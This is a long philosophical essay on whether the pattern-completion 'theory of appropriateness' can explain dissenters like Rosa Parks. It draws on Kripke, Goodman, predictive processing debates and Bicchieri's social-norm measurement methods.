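# Dissent as the completion of a higher-order or minority pattern

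## What does it mean to say that a dissenter completes a pattern?

Pattern-completion theories of social behaviour hold that people decide what to do by predicting what usually follows in similar situations, much as a language model continues a text. Dissenters look like counterexamples. In December 1955 the driver of a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama, told four black passengers to stand so that a white man could sit. Three of them stood. Rosa Parks stayed in her seat, and the police arrested her. The city's law, its riders' long-standing habits, the example of the people beside her and the likely punishment all favoured standing, so if people act by continuing the usual sequence, Parks should have stood too.

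One answer is that Parks did continue a sequence, but a different one from that of the passengers around her. This report uses "the reply" for the general claim that dissenters also complete a pattern, though not the one their neighbours follow. A dissenter here is someone who knowingly departs from local practice and treats the departure as right. Local practice is what most people around the actor do and approve of in the situation. A passenger who stayed seated because she had not heard the driver would not have been dissenting.

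### The theory of appropriateness

The reply defends a theory that a group of researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, has worked out in detail. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) covers both people and machines. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) restates the part about people more briefly. An online index of the series, *A Guide to the Theory of Appropriateness Papers*, describes the core idea as completing patterns based on what a culture has taught people to expect.

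The main rival is rational-choice theory, on which a person lists the options, works out the consequences of each and takes the one with the highest expected value. A theory of that kind needs someone to specify in advance what the person values. Leibo and colleagues do without built-in values. They model a person as someone who answers three questions, which they take from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen:

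1. What sort of situation am I in?
2. Who am I, or what sort of person do I take myself to be?
3. How do people of my sort act when they are in this position?

The answer to the last question is the act. The questions describe how a mind organises information on the way to a decision, and nobody has to recite them inwardly. People also learn which questions to ask. On this view, an economist compares expected values because economists have learned to decide that way and their colleagues reject work done otherwise, which makes calculation a custom too. So the theory cannot set dissenters aside as people who stopped following custom and started to think for themselves, because thinking for oneself is also learned.

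### How the model produces an act

The formal model has four parts. An actor receives an observation *o* in words. The actor has a memory *M* of past episodes and a pattern-completion network *p*, which Leibo and colleagues treat as a large language model inside the head. The global workspace *z*, a term from neuroscience, sits between these and temporarily gathers whatever is relevant to the present decision.

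A decision starts when the observation enters the workspace. The actor then adds thoughts, goals, recollections and plans as short strings of text, which the theory calls assemblies. It gets some from memory by turning the current workspace into a query and retrieving the most similar stored episode. It gets others from *p* by asking the network a question, such as how hungry one is, and keeping the answer. Each new assembly depends on the observation and all earlier assemblies. Finally, the actor asks what this person does next and samples an action *a* from *p*(*a* | *z*), the probability of each action given the contents of the workspace. A record of the episode then goes into memory, where it can influence later decisions.

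In the papers' example, a woman called Alice sees an apple and a banana on the table, and she remembers "Alice is hungry" and "Alice likes to eat apples". When asked what Alice does next, the network will probably answer that she eats the apple, and that prediction is her action. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. If she instead remembers "It is forbidden to eat apples", she is also less likely to eat the apple, perhaps even less likely than after Bob's request. She will remember this rule on many other occasions, whereas Bob's request matters only in this situation. If a plate replaces the banana, Alice needs no memory to stop her from eating the plate, because the network's weights, the numbers fixed by training, already contain that much common sense.

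Leibo and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that adults who share a culture and a language have nearly the same *p* for customary situations, so that people differ mainly in their memories. On that assumption, Parks and the three passengers who stood up had much the same network, and a defender of the theory has to explain her dissent by what she remembered or what the moment brought to her mind. In practice, repeated experience can also change a person's weights over time.

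Because the action is a random draw, the model also occasionally produces odd behaviour with no special cause. This does little to explain dissenters. Someone who acted oddly by chance would not be convinced that the act was right, and there would be no reason to expect them to do it again.

### Precedent, sanction and norm

A precedent is a remembered or observed case of someone acting a certain way in a similar situation. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, Leibo and colleagues define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Here, "reproduce" means that if the source had been different, the copy would have been different too. Doing something because it works better than the alternatives does not count, even if the person learned it from others.

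The definition uses a thought experiment in which an actor remembers people doing *a* in some context, and a fraction *f* of those memories is rewritten so that the people did *a′* instead. The actor is convention-sensitive if rewriting all of them makes *a* less probable and *a′* more probable. In the version that takes context into account, the probability of *a′* must also rise steadily as *f* grows. In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues give the example of an actor whose every memory of someone saying "hello" is changed to a memory of someone saying "duck duck duck". The actor will then greet people with "duck duck duck".

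Conventions differ in scope, the set of people who reproduce them. A family's way of keeping birthdays has narrow scope, while a convention among strangers across a whole society has generic scope. Leibo and colleagues infer from the definition of a convention that, where one exists, an observer can predict what a person will do from what the others are doing.

A sanction is any expression of social approval or disapproval, from a frown to prison. In this theory it functions as information, whereas a rational-choice theorist would treat it as a penalty. Someone who hears a friend call the prime minister's conduct disgraceful learns something about how prime ministers ought to behave, though the prime minister never hears the remark. A behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning with generic scope encourages it or discourages the alternative. A norm therefore rests on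 a convention about what to approve of, and no individual can change it alone, because one person's example is a weak precedent against everyone else's. Leibo and colleagues also conjecture that populations with established norms tend to keep them and that newcomers adopt them.

Explicit norms, such as laws, regulations and proverbs, are norms that people can recall and state as rules. In the model, they are stored in memory and have an effect only when they enter the workspace. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to somebody in conversation, are hard to state exactly. They are learned into the weights of *p* through repetition and guide action without being retrieved. An explicit norm can become implicit through long practice. When the two conflict, the implicit norm usually prevails, at least in private; in public, the prospect of punishment can lead people to follow a law instead.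 Leibo and colleagues hold that only repetition, not argument, changes an implicit norm.

### From the objection to the reply

Under these definitions, dissent is harder to explain than it first seemed. In a settled community, almost every precedent a person remembers favours local practice, and so do the sanctions. By the corollary about conventions, her neighbours' behaviour predicts hers. That prediction fails for a dissenter, even though she knows what her neighbours do and what they will think of her.

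The reply begins with the example of Alice, who sits alone at the table in the papers. Suppose instead that eight other people sit around it, all eating apples, and that Alice has a lifetime of memories in which people at such tables ate apples and nobody minded. She will almost certainly take one. But if she also has the memory in which eating apples is forbidden, and it carries enough weight, she refuses what everyone else is eating. The network, the questions and the sampling are the same in both cases, and only the text that Alice is continuing differs.

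The dissenter answers one of the first two questions differently from her neighbours. She may see a different kind of situation (an injustice, say, where they see a driver's instruction) or consider herself a different kind of person. Her answer to the third question therefore differs too. This leaves open where Alice's prohibition came from, and the reply takes four forms, depending on the source.

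The refusal may come from a principle. Alice has learned that one should never accept stolen goods, and she knows that the apples came from a neighbour's orchard. Her rule is a higher-order pattern, a general rule that covers many situations and can conflict with local practice in one of them. It works as an explicit norm that enters the workspace, and *p* continues from the rule to the refusal. This is a difficulty for the theory, because if implicit norms usually override explicit ones, a principle newly learned from a book should lose to lifelong habits. Leibo and colleagues also write of the "poverty of proverbs", meaning that rules short enough to remember mostly contain too little detail to settle real cases. The theory therefore predicts, perhaps wrongly, that a dissenter who acts on principle has practised the principle for years or has other people's approval behind it.

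Alice may instead come from a village where nobody eats apples. She then follows a minority pattern, a way of acting established in a smaller or more distant group than the one around her. The village is her reference group, the group whose standards she uses to judge conduct, whether or not she still belongs to it. This form is the closest to the published text. Leibo and colleagues observe that when the sanctions of a small circle, such as family or friends, differ from those of society at large, a person can behave in a way that is appropriate to the circle but inappropriate to society. They also describe someone who, after enough encouragement from others, comes to think "I am a vegetarian", and whose network eventually absorbs the thought, so that news of cheap meat makes no difference.

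The people who set the pattern may also be long dead. Suppose Alice's church has fasted from apples for centuries, and she grew up on stories of believers who kept the fast despite great hardship. Leibo and colleagues mention a similar historical case, the religious dissenters who suffered persecution rather than change how many fingers they used to make the sign of the cross. They cite it as evidence that people will fight over customs with no material consequence. The case supports the reply equally well, because these dissenters in the seventeenth-century Russian church were continuing an older practice after the authorities imposed a new one. But it is a poor model for dissenters in general, since many of them refuse something their own forebears did without a qualm.

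Last, Alice may expect a verdict from an imagined audience, such as God, posterity or an ideal observer, that is not present and may not exist. The theory has some room for this, because a sanction can shape conduct without anyone delivering it to the person concerned. The 2024 paper by Leibo and colleagues includes an example from the philosopher Peter Railton. A traveller named Martha would hesitate to telephone an old acquaintance in Tokyo, partly because his partner might think the call improper, though she does not know whether he has one. Martha can guess how a partner might react because she has met plenty of other people's partners, but nobody can have memories of how posterity judged earlier cases. A dissenter has to predict its judgement from something else, perhaps a principle or the views of a group whose opinion the dissenter already values.

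So the four forms overlap, and a single church can supply a rule, a congregation, a line of forebears and a God. They are still worth distinguishing, because the form of Alice's dissent determines which of her memories one would have to change to make her eat the apple. If she is following her village, new memories of villagers eating apples should be enough. If she is following the rule about stolen goods, those memories should not sway her, but learning that somebody had paid for the apples should change her mind at once.

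### What the authors themselves say

The reply can be built from remarks in the two papers, though neither states it in this form. Leibo and colleagues (2026) write that appropriateness is "not an inherently conservative force", and that demands for reform often rest on appeals to identity and not only on rational calculation. They credit the point about reform to March and Olsen, as they had in 2024. They also deny that people are "culturally programmed dopes who simply conform", on the grounds that a person moves among several overlapping communities and that identities take shape in context rather than being fixed.

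Leibo and colleagues (2024) describe each person as subject to many influences at once, some common to the whole society and others peculiar to a family or circle of friends, which "cause deviations from the norm". Their example is a driver on a road where the posted limit is 65 miles an hour but everybody does 75. One day the driver thinks of himself as a law-abiding citizen and keeps to 65. Another day he is in a hurry and does 75. Which he does depends on *p*, given the context. Beyond the general precedence of implicit norms and the effect of likely sanctions, they offer no rule for which influence will prevail, and that is what we most want to know about dissent. A great many people in Montgomery had reason to think of themselves as victims of an injustice, yet on most days nearly all of them stood up when told to.

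The 2024 paper discusses Parks herself but does not use the reply to explain her. It lists her among people with reasons to act *in*appropriately, as a "norm entrepreneur", someone who breaks a norm in public to register disapproval and weaken support for it. On that description, her refusal was a means to an end. The theory can account for this too. If the workspace contains a goal, *p* will continue with the steps that people usually take towards such a goal, so Parks did what a campaigner does. But this is a different explanation from loyalty to a principle or to a church, because a campaigner who expects no effect has no reason to stay seated, whereas a believer may stay seated anyway.

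Leibo and colleagues do not claim that local practice is right because it is appropriate. They give slavery as an example of conduct that whole societies once held appropriate and that people now find abhorrent. Their theory describes how people come to act, and so does the reply. The reply has to explain why a dissenter thought her refusal was right, but it can leave open whether she was correct.

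The full reply, which has four forms and claims to cover dissenters generally, is therefore a reconstruction, and Leibo and colleagues have not committed themselves to it. Its failure would not refute everything they say about ordinary conduct, but it would show that their account does not extend to dissenters.

The reply saves the theory only if someone could identify the dissenter's pattern from facts available before she acted: what she had seen and been taught, whose opinion she cared about, and what she had practised. Those facts must also have affected her choice, so that with different memories she would have acted differently. And they must make it possible to predict who will go along with their neighbours as well as who will not. For example, someone who knew about Alice's village could predict that she would refuse the apple and that the eight others, who had never been there,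 would eat it.

Saying that a dissenter completes a pattern would make the theory empty if the pattern could be named only after the act, since almost any act fits some pattern. This is a real risk, because Leibo and colleagues say that their theory and its reward-based rivals are both "general enough to account for all the facts", and they argue for theirs on grounds of simplicity. Suppose an observer waits until Alice has pushed the apple away and then says that she was completing the pattern of her village. If she had eaten it, the observer could have said that people join in at meals. Neither statement would explain why she did one thing and not the other.

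## If every act fits some pattern, what does the theory rule out?

Leibo and colleagues call one person's departure from an established convention a low-probability completion, so the theory of appropriateness predicts that people will seldom refuse, alone, to do what everyone around them does, and will hardly ever keep refusing for years. Steadfast dissenters count against that prediction. The reply that these dissenters are completing a higher-order or minority pattern removes the conflict, but it may also remove the prediction.

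The charge that the reply is empty runs as follows:

1. A finite record of what someone has seen and done fits many patterns.
2. Whatever she does next, at least one of those patterns leads to it.
3. The reply does not fix in advance which pattern she will complete.
4. A defender can therefore always name a pattern that she completed.
5. A claim that fits every possible act gives nobody grounds to expect one act over another, so it explains none of them.

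Philosophers working on meaning, induction and norms have made a strong case that a record of past behaviour always fits more than one pattern. If they are right, defenders of the reply must show that something else determines the pattern before the dissenter acts.

### Rules, grue and regularities

Ludwig Wittgenstein stated this difficulty as a paradox in section 201 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He wrote that a rule cannot determine what to do, because any action accords with it on some interpretation. But any action also conflicts with it on some interpretation, so it no longer makes sense to speak of accord or conflict. Suppose Alice has learned to do as her hosts do, and eats apples when they do on Monday and Tuesday. On Wednesday she refuses an apple she believes is stolen, pointing out that her hosts never eat food they believe to be stolen. Eating the apple and refusing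 it both follow the rule, on different interpretations of what her hosts do.

Saul Kripke built a sceptical argument on this passage in 1982, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out the steps. Someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 adds 68 and 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the right answer is 5, because by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both functions. The sceptic accepts that her memory and arithmetic are sound, but asks what fact about her past makes it true that she meant plus. That fact would also have to show why she *ought* to answer 125, which a description of her habits does not do.

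Alice's dinners have the same structure. Until now she has always eaten with fewer than eight companions and taken what they took. Her record fits both "take what the others take" and "take what the others take in small company, and refuse in large company". When she sits down with eight others and refuses the apple, she breaks the first pattern but continues the second.

Kripke's solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, appeals to the community. We may say that a speaker means plus by "plus" if her answers agree with ours in enough cases. A dissenter lacks this agreement with the people around her, so by the standard of the others at the table, Alice has made a mistake. A defender who wants to say she followed a rule correctly must find another community whose answers match hers. The village where nobody eats apples would do, but the choice of community is then as open as the choice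 between plus and quus was.

Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about prediction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Goodman calls an emerald "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined by then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which give different predictions for emeralds first examined after that date. Suppose a bus passenger in Montgomery gave up her seat all forty times a driver told her to before December 1955. Her record fits "she stands when told to" and "she stands when told to until the end of November and stays seated from then on" equally well. If she keeps her seat the forty-first time, she completes the dissenter's pattern while breaking the conformist's.

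The theory of appropriateness has an answer to these puzzles. A pattern-completion network *p* trained on human language would assign very low probability to a passenger who changes her habits on an arbitrary date or to a diner who counts her companions. Goodman similarly held that we project "green" and not "grue" because people have long made predictions with the word "green", which has become entrenched. But this rules out only the bizarre patterns. Principles, home villages, churches and a watching God are all entrenched, and *p* could continue fluently from any of them. Explaining dissent requires comparing patterns that everybody finds natural, and their probabilities depend on which of them is already in the workspace.

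The philosopher Robert Brandom raises the same objection to attempts to define norms as regularities in behaviour. He calls it gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to get a desired result. *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) explains that any stretch of behaviour fits infinitely many norms. Adding dispositions, meaning what people would do in circumstances that have not arisen, does not help, because dispositions still do not specify when somebody has violated the norm. Brandom's remedy is to add sanctions, so that a practice contains an implicit norm when departures from the regularity provoke disapproval.

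Leibo and colleagues take the same two steps with their test of rewritten memories and their appeal to sanctions. But a record of sanctions also fits more than one pattern. Suppose the diners have frowned at three people who each refused an apple without a word. Their frowns fit both "we disapprove of refusing apples" and "we disapprove of refusing without an explanation". If Alice refuses and explains why, she defies the norm on the first description and follows it on the second. The diners' reaction to her would help decide between these two, but countless other descriptions would still fit. Leibo and colleagues also hold that people learn by convention whether a signal expresses approval or disapproval, so a member of a group that prides itself on annoying the neighbours could take the frowns as encouragement. Dissenters do sometimes react that way, but a defender of the theory who may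 read any frown as either discouragement or encouragement can explain both eating and refusing.

### How three other theories answered the charge

Psychological egoism is the theory that everyone ultimately desires only their own welfare. Joel Feinberg's *Psychological Egoism* (1978) traces part of the theory's appeal to people confusing a tautology, that every voluntary act springs from a motive of the agent's own, with the factual claim that every such motive is selfish. The factual claim does not follow from the tautology. Feinberg retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln stopped a coach to save some piglets from drowning, then told his companion that he had acted selfishly because he would otherwise have had no peace of mind all day. Feinberg answers that the rescue could give Lincoln peace of mind only if he already cared about the pigs.

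Defenders of the reply can make the same mistake. Given the theory, it is close to a tautology that a dissenter completes some pattern in her own mind. But it is a factual claim, needing its own evidence, that she adopted the pattern from other people and would have acted differently if they had set a different example.

An egoist can protect the theory by widening "selfish" until it means no more than "motivated". *Hauptli's Supplement on Feinberg's "Psychological Egoism"* (2013) quotes Feinberg's objection that a person understands an empirical hypothesis only if he knows what would count as evidence against it. Widening the word also erases a useful distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades with one who pushes somebody onto it to save himself. If doing what one most wants is selfish, the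 two are equally selfish. Likewise, if Parks and the passengers who stood up all completed patterns, "completing a pattern" does not explain the difference between them. The claim could still be true. Hauptli cites J. L. Mackie's remark that everything could really be red, although we would then not notice redness or have a word for it. All conduct could similarly be pattern completion, but we would still need something else to explain why Parks stayed in her seat.

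Egoism regained its content when the psychologist Daniel Batson, one of its critics, and his colleagues split it into specific hypotheses and tested them. Researchers already knew that people who feel empathy for someone in trouble help more. If they help to end their own distress, an easy way to escape should reduce helping. If they help because they fear that others will think badly of them, secrecy should reduce it. Neither did, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and hypotheses about guilt and self-reward also predicted the results less well than genuine concern for the other person. An egoist can still suggest that the subjects did not believe leaving the room would end their distress, but researchers can test for that belief. Some egoists have retreated to what Gregory Kavka calls predominant egoism, which holds that people act unselfishly only rarely, and then mostly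 when they sacrifice little or benefit those close to them. This view has content and may well be true, but it no longer claims that all acts are selfish. Defenders of the reply could retreat in a similar way, by claiming only that most dissenters complete a pattern they learned from others.

Economists faced the same objection about utility. If a person's preferences are whatever her choices reveal, then "people choose what they prefer" cannot be false. Their answer, which goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938, was to require consistency. Someone who takes the banana when she could have had the apple must not take the apple on another occasion when she could have had the banana. It therefore takes at least two choices to refute the theory. The theory rules out some behavior as long as the economist holds the person's tastes and the description of the options fixed. Amartya Sen gave the example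 of a polite guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes one when there are two. The guest looks inconsistent until the economist treats "the last apple" and "an apple" as different options. With enough distinctions of this kind, any series of choices is consistent.

Leibo and colleagues criticise inferring preferences from choices because the method assumes that tastes stay constant. They write that the model fails if somebody's behaviour shows a preference for rock music at one time and for electronic music later. Their own theory can accommodate this change, because the most probable completion changes with the person's memories and context. They present this flexibility as an advantage, and for describing real people it probably is one. But the model they criticise at least rules out changes in taste. The theory of appropriateness would have to specify which new memories bring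 about which new tastes before its flexibility counted as an explanation.

### The dark room

Predictive processing is the theory most similar to pattern completion, and Leibo and colleagues cite one version of it, active inference, in support of their own view. According to predictive processing, the mind's central aim is to minimise prediction error, the mismatch between what it expects and what it senses. People can reduce this error by revising their expectations or by acting to make them come true. The objection is that people should then want to stay in a dark, silent room, since hardly anything is more predictable, but they soon find it unbearable.

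In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), the psychologists Sun and Firestone examine answers to the problem, including the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that people do not expect to find themselves in dark rooms, so being in one is surprising and leaving reduces the surprise. They grant that this would explain why people leave, but argue that it is either false, because people hold no such predictions about themselves, or trivially true, because the same kind of explanation fits any behaviour. For example, one could say that people dance because they predict that they will not stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this with B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves without any reward, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves,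 and Chomsky objected in 1959 that the term "reinforcement" had lost its explanatory force.

Sun and Firestone also discuss a case that bears directly on dissent, in which a thirsty person could remove the mismatch between expecting to drink and not drinking by ceasing to expect a drink. To explain why she drinks instead, a defender of the theory might suppose that the prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty" can't be revised. Yet people on hunger strike or keeping a religious fast apparently do revise it. The defender could add exceptions for strikes and fasts, but nobody is born knowing about fasting, and after enough exceptions the prediction only describes what people did.

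In one reply, *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that people hold optimistic predictions about their own future and act to fulfil them. People act on the prediction with the highest precision, which is roughly the confidence the mind places in it. In a hunger striker or a martyr, they write, social or ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than bodily ones. They insist that the theory is testable, because once researchers specify an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, everything else follows. In another reply, *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that an organism that minimises error over the long term has to learn about the world, so it will leave the room to explore even though exploring brings surprises at first. They formalise this as expected free energy, a quantity that includes a term rewarding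 information gain, and they point to models that make specific predictions about eye movements.

These answers make the theory testable in some cases but not in others. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite placebo research in which experimenters changed how confidently people expected pain relief, and the relief changed accordingly. The experimenters set the precision of the expectation before they observed the result. For the hunger striker, Van de Cruys and colleagues name possible sources of precision, such as repetition or the influence of parents and peers, but give no way to predict whose ideology will outweigh hunger. Anyone who infers from her refusal to eat that her ideology had higher precision is identifying the pattern only after the act.

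Sun and Firestone reply in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that optimism brings back the desires that predictive processing was supposed to replace. An optimistic ascetic expects a day of solitary meditation where others would expect a feast, and her prediction counts as optimistic only because she wants to meditate. They also find the appeal to the long term vague, since Seth and colleagues do not specify whether it means a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. And many predictions do not fulfil themselves. Someone who expects to drink too much this evening may ask friends to watch her, but if her mind acted to confirm its predictions, she ought to drink more.

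That last objection is also a problem for a theory in which the prediction of what Alice will do *is* her action. Alice may know that she always gives way at family dinners, expect to give way again, and ask a friend to hold her to her refusal. The theory of appropriateness explains this better than predictive processing does, because its actor samples a likely next step and isn't driven to make all her forecasts come true. Asking a friend for help is a likely step for someone who fears her own weakness. But giving way as usual would also have been a likely step, and the theory could have explained that equally well.

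The philosopher Colin Klein (2020) points out in *Predictive Processing* that capturing a phenomenon, however precisely, does not show that one has found the mechanism behind it. Even if observers could match a pattern to every dissenter in history, they would not have shown that dissenters decide by continuing patterns.

### Who chooses the dissenter's reference group?

Leibo and colleagues object that rational-choice theory requires the modeller to assign numbers to a person's values in advance, and that small changes in those numbers can alter the result dramatically. They call choosing these numbers "underconstrained and theoretically fraught". They argue that their own theory lets preferences emerge from experience and requires only one mechanism, whereas rational-choice theory requires a maximiser and a utility function for every context.

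But Leibo and colleagues wrote the memories that make Alice eat the apple or leave it. A modeller who writes "Alice comes from a village where nobody eats apples" chooses Alice's reference group much as an economist chooses a utility function, and can make her refuse or accept by changing a line. Prose may allow even more freedom than numbers, because apple, banana and nothing can be ranked in only a few ways, whereas a memory can contain anything the modeller can write.

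The defence is that the line about the village can itself result from Alice's earlier experiences. In comments on the forum LessWrong, Joel Leibo, the lead author of both papers, describes someone who hears rock music at home, goes to rock concerts with friends and rarely hears classical music. When the person later asks what kind of person he is, the network summarises these memories as "I am the kind of person who likes rock music", and the summary then influences what he chooses to play. A reference group could emerge in the same way. The modeller would supply Alice's childhood, and the simulation would produce her loyalty to the village. This differs from assigning her a utility function, because two modellers who disagreed about her childhood could ask people who witnessed it, whereas they would have no way to look up her utility for apples.

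The modeller still has some discretion. Alice has thousands of memories and has belonged to several groups, and the simulation has to retrieve some of those memories at the table. Which ones come up depends on the query and the similarity measure the modeller has chosen, and on the questions Alice asks herself. "What kind of person am I?" may bring up the village, while "What would my hosts like me to do?" probably will not. For simplicity, Leibo and colleagues ignore individual differences in which questions people learn to ask. Under that assumption, Alice and the other diners ask the same questions, so the modeller cannot adjust them for her alone. The parallel with rational choice holds for the other settings if the modeller picks them after finding out that Alice refused, but it fails if the modeller set them identically for all nine people at the table before any of them reached for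 an apple.

### The defence that a framework need not be falsifiable

Another reply to the charge is that the general claim was never meant to be testable. Seth and colleagues give this reply for the free energy principle, the general form of predictive processing. They write that the principle is a framework whose value lies in the testable hypotheses it generates, so attempts to prove or falsify the principle itself miss the point. They cite the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists work within research programmes, protecting a core of basic assumptions and revising the more specific hypotheses around it when predictions fail. He called a programme progressive if the revisions lead to new predictions that turn out to be correct, and degenerating if they only account for results that were already known.

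Leibo said something similar when a commenter on the forum brought up the effect of fetal alcohol syndrome on emotional regulation. He accepted that the effect is real and said he did not see how to model it with the theory of appropriateness. He wrote that all theories are wrong in some ways and that the only way to judge them is by whether they are useful. He claimed his theory is a useful improvement on the rational-actor theory, which has trouble with the same effect.

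The defence has some force when applied to dissenters. Nobody rejects probability theory for being unfalsifiable, and people routinely test particular models built with it. "Dissenters complete a pattern" could likewise be an instruction to look for the pattern, which researchers follow by building models of particular people and testing whether those models fail.

But a defender who treats the theory as an instruction can no longer present the reply as a discovery about dissenters, because an instruction is neither true nor false. Nor can the defender count each abolitionist or conscientious objector who had a tradition to draw on as evidence for the framework, since one who had none would not have counted against it. The evidence has to come from specific models, and Leibo and colleagues do not offer one that would have picked out Parks from the other passengers. A defender who appeals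 to the theory's usefulness also needs to say what it is useful for, since it may be very useful for simulating a crowd in which nearly everybody conforms but of little use for predicting who will not.

Sun and Firestone find the framework defence "a little too clever" and suggest asking instead which mental phenomena the framework explains. They note that nobody could falsify reinforcement as a concept, but the thesis that it captures all of human behaviour could be refuted. Similarly, pattern completion can serve as a framework without risk of refutation, but a single well-documented dissenter whose choice did not depend on any precedent or sanction would refute the claim that it accounts for *all* dissenters.

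A defender will respond to such a case by revising the model, as Lakatos would expect, and the revision can be good or bad. Suppose Alice eats the apple despite her village's rule against it. The modeller may add that villagers relax the rule when they are guests. If she then refuses apples in her own kitchen, and other villagers eat them when visiting, the modeller has learned something about the village. If the only evidence for the exception is that Alice ate the apple, it is no better than the clause about fasting that Sun and Firestone refused to accept as an explanation.

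## How can the pattern be named before the dissenter acts?

Suppose a defender of the reply writes down before dinner that Alice will refuse the apple and that the other eight diners will eat theirs. The forecast is wrong if Alice eats hers or any of the others refuses. To make such a forecast, the defender needs a way to find out in advance whose standards a person uses. To show that those standards caused the refusal, the defender has to change them and see whether Alice still refuses. Comparing the forecast with rival explanations over many choices requires a common measure of how well each predicts.

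### Measuring the reference group in advance

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's method for finding out whose conduct and opinions a person heeds starts from a distinction between conditional and unconditional preferences, which she draws in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Someone has a conditional preference for following a rule if they want to follow it only while they expect enough other people to follow it (an empirical expectation) and to think that they should (a normative expectation). Some people want to follow it only if they also believe that others may punish or reward them. Someone has an unconditional preference if they would want to do the same thing whatever others did or thought. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not anyone else does, but she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her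 co-workers to go by seniority.

In these terms, the simplest version of the reply holds that Alice's preference for refusing apples is conditional on what her village does and thinks, and that the people at the table hardly affect it. The people whose actions and views do affect it make up her reference network, Bicchieri's term for a reference group. Researchers have to discover who belongs to this network. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) explains how, using the example of fathers who marry off daughters under 18.

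One proposal is to ask a father when his daughters married, what a father gains and loses by an early wedding, and whether he thinks early marriage is good. He then guesses how many of 100 young wives in his community married before they were 18, and how many of 100 older men there approve of this. A father who approves of early marriage may be following a moral rule. One who neither approves nor sees any advantage, but guesses that nearly everyone else marries their daughters early and approves of it, is probably following a social norm.

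To find out whose approval a person needs, Bicchieri and colleagues use vignettes, short stories about an invented character. In one, a respectable family wants its son to marry Mr Badji's daughter, who is fifteen and still at school. In some versions the other men of the village say that a good father accepts such an offer, and in others a mother-in-law or a religious leader says so. Respondents reveal something about their own reference network if they expect Mr Badji to listen to one of these people and ignore another. Some people in a network also have more influence than others. According to a review of Bicchieri's later book *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the custom of not breastfeeding babies from birth may depend above all on the disapproval that young mothers expect from their mothers-in-law.

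The same technique would work for Alice. A month before the dinner, a researcher could tell all nine diners about a guest who is offered an apple, varying whether her hosts, her employer or the people of her home village would disapprove of her eating it. If only Alice thinks the guest would refuse for the village's sake, the researcher can seal a forecast that Alice will refuse and the other eight will eat. This forecast has to be more accurate than simply predicting that everyone will eat, which would be right for eight of the nine.

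Such a forecast should rest on what a person *believes* her group approves of, as an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez shows. Each proposer had ten dollars and could split the money evenly with a responder, keep eight dollars, or let a coin decide between the two. If the responder rejected the offer, neither got anything. The experimenters paid proposers for guessing correctly how many responders considered each option fair. On average, proposers guessed that 79% of responders thought the coin flip fair, when only 52% did. Yet proposers who expected more approval for the coin flip were more likely to choose it. Alice's village may have taken up apples since she left, but if she hasn't heard about it, the reply implies that she will still refuse.

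But asking people about their expectations can change what they do. In one version of the experiment, Bicchieri and Chavez asked before the game and found that the questions influenced play, so in a later study they asked afterwards. A researcher forecasting dissent has to ask beforehand, but could do so well ahead, include the apple among many other topics, and leave a comparison group unasked to see whether the questions themselves produce dissent.

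Future dissenters also have good reason to hide their opinions. For sensitive questions, Bicchieri and colleagues favour a method in which respondents secretly toss a coin, say "yes" if it lands tails, and tell the truth if it lands heads. About half get heads, so doubling the share who say "no" gives the share of the population whose honest answer is "no". The method works because nobody can tell what any one respondent believes, but for the same reason it can't predict which person will dissent.

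Even a correct account of someone's principles may not be enough to predict what they will do. *The Rules We Live By* opens with a culture in which the law forbids bribery and many people condemn it, yet bribing officials is widespread and tolerated. Bicchieri doubts that we could predict whether a man will pay a bribe from his personal view alone, though we could come closer if we also knew the cues in the situation. A forecast about Alice must likewise specify what at the table will remind her of the village, perhaps another villager among the guests. If nothing does, the theory predicts that she will eat.

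### Swapping the precedents

A correct forecast would not show that the village's example *causes* Alice to refuse, since she may just dislike apples, as many people from her village do. To find out, we can use the theory's definition of convention sensitivity, which concerns what an actor would do with different memories.

The test changes a fraction *f* of the actor's memories of one act into memories of another. Leibo and colleagues allow these to be memories of anyone's conduct, including the actor's own. This is too broad for a dissenter because, according to the reply, some people's conduct matters to her much more than other people's. The obvious fix is to edit only the memories about one named group. If Alice follows her village, rewriting her memories of villagers refusing apples should make her more likely to eat one, and the effect should grow with *f*. Rewriting the same number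 of memories of strangers refusing apples should have much less effect.

The 2024 paper by Leibo and colleagues also defines a threshold, the smallest *f* at which the probability of the new act exceeds some chosen level. If that level is one half, the threshold measures how strongly the village's example influences Alice. If rewriting a tenth of her memories of the village is enough to make her eat, her dissent is fragile. If she still refuses after a researcher has rewritten all of them, either the defender has named the wrong source or her refusal no longer depends on stored memories. If Alice is following a principle, the researcher would need to edit different memories. For a principle of refusing stolen goods, the relevant precedents include people who turned down stolen cloth or tools, and her memories of apples may not matter at all.

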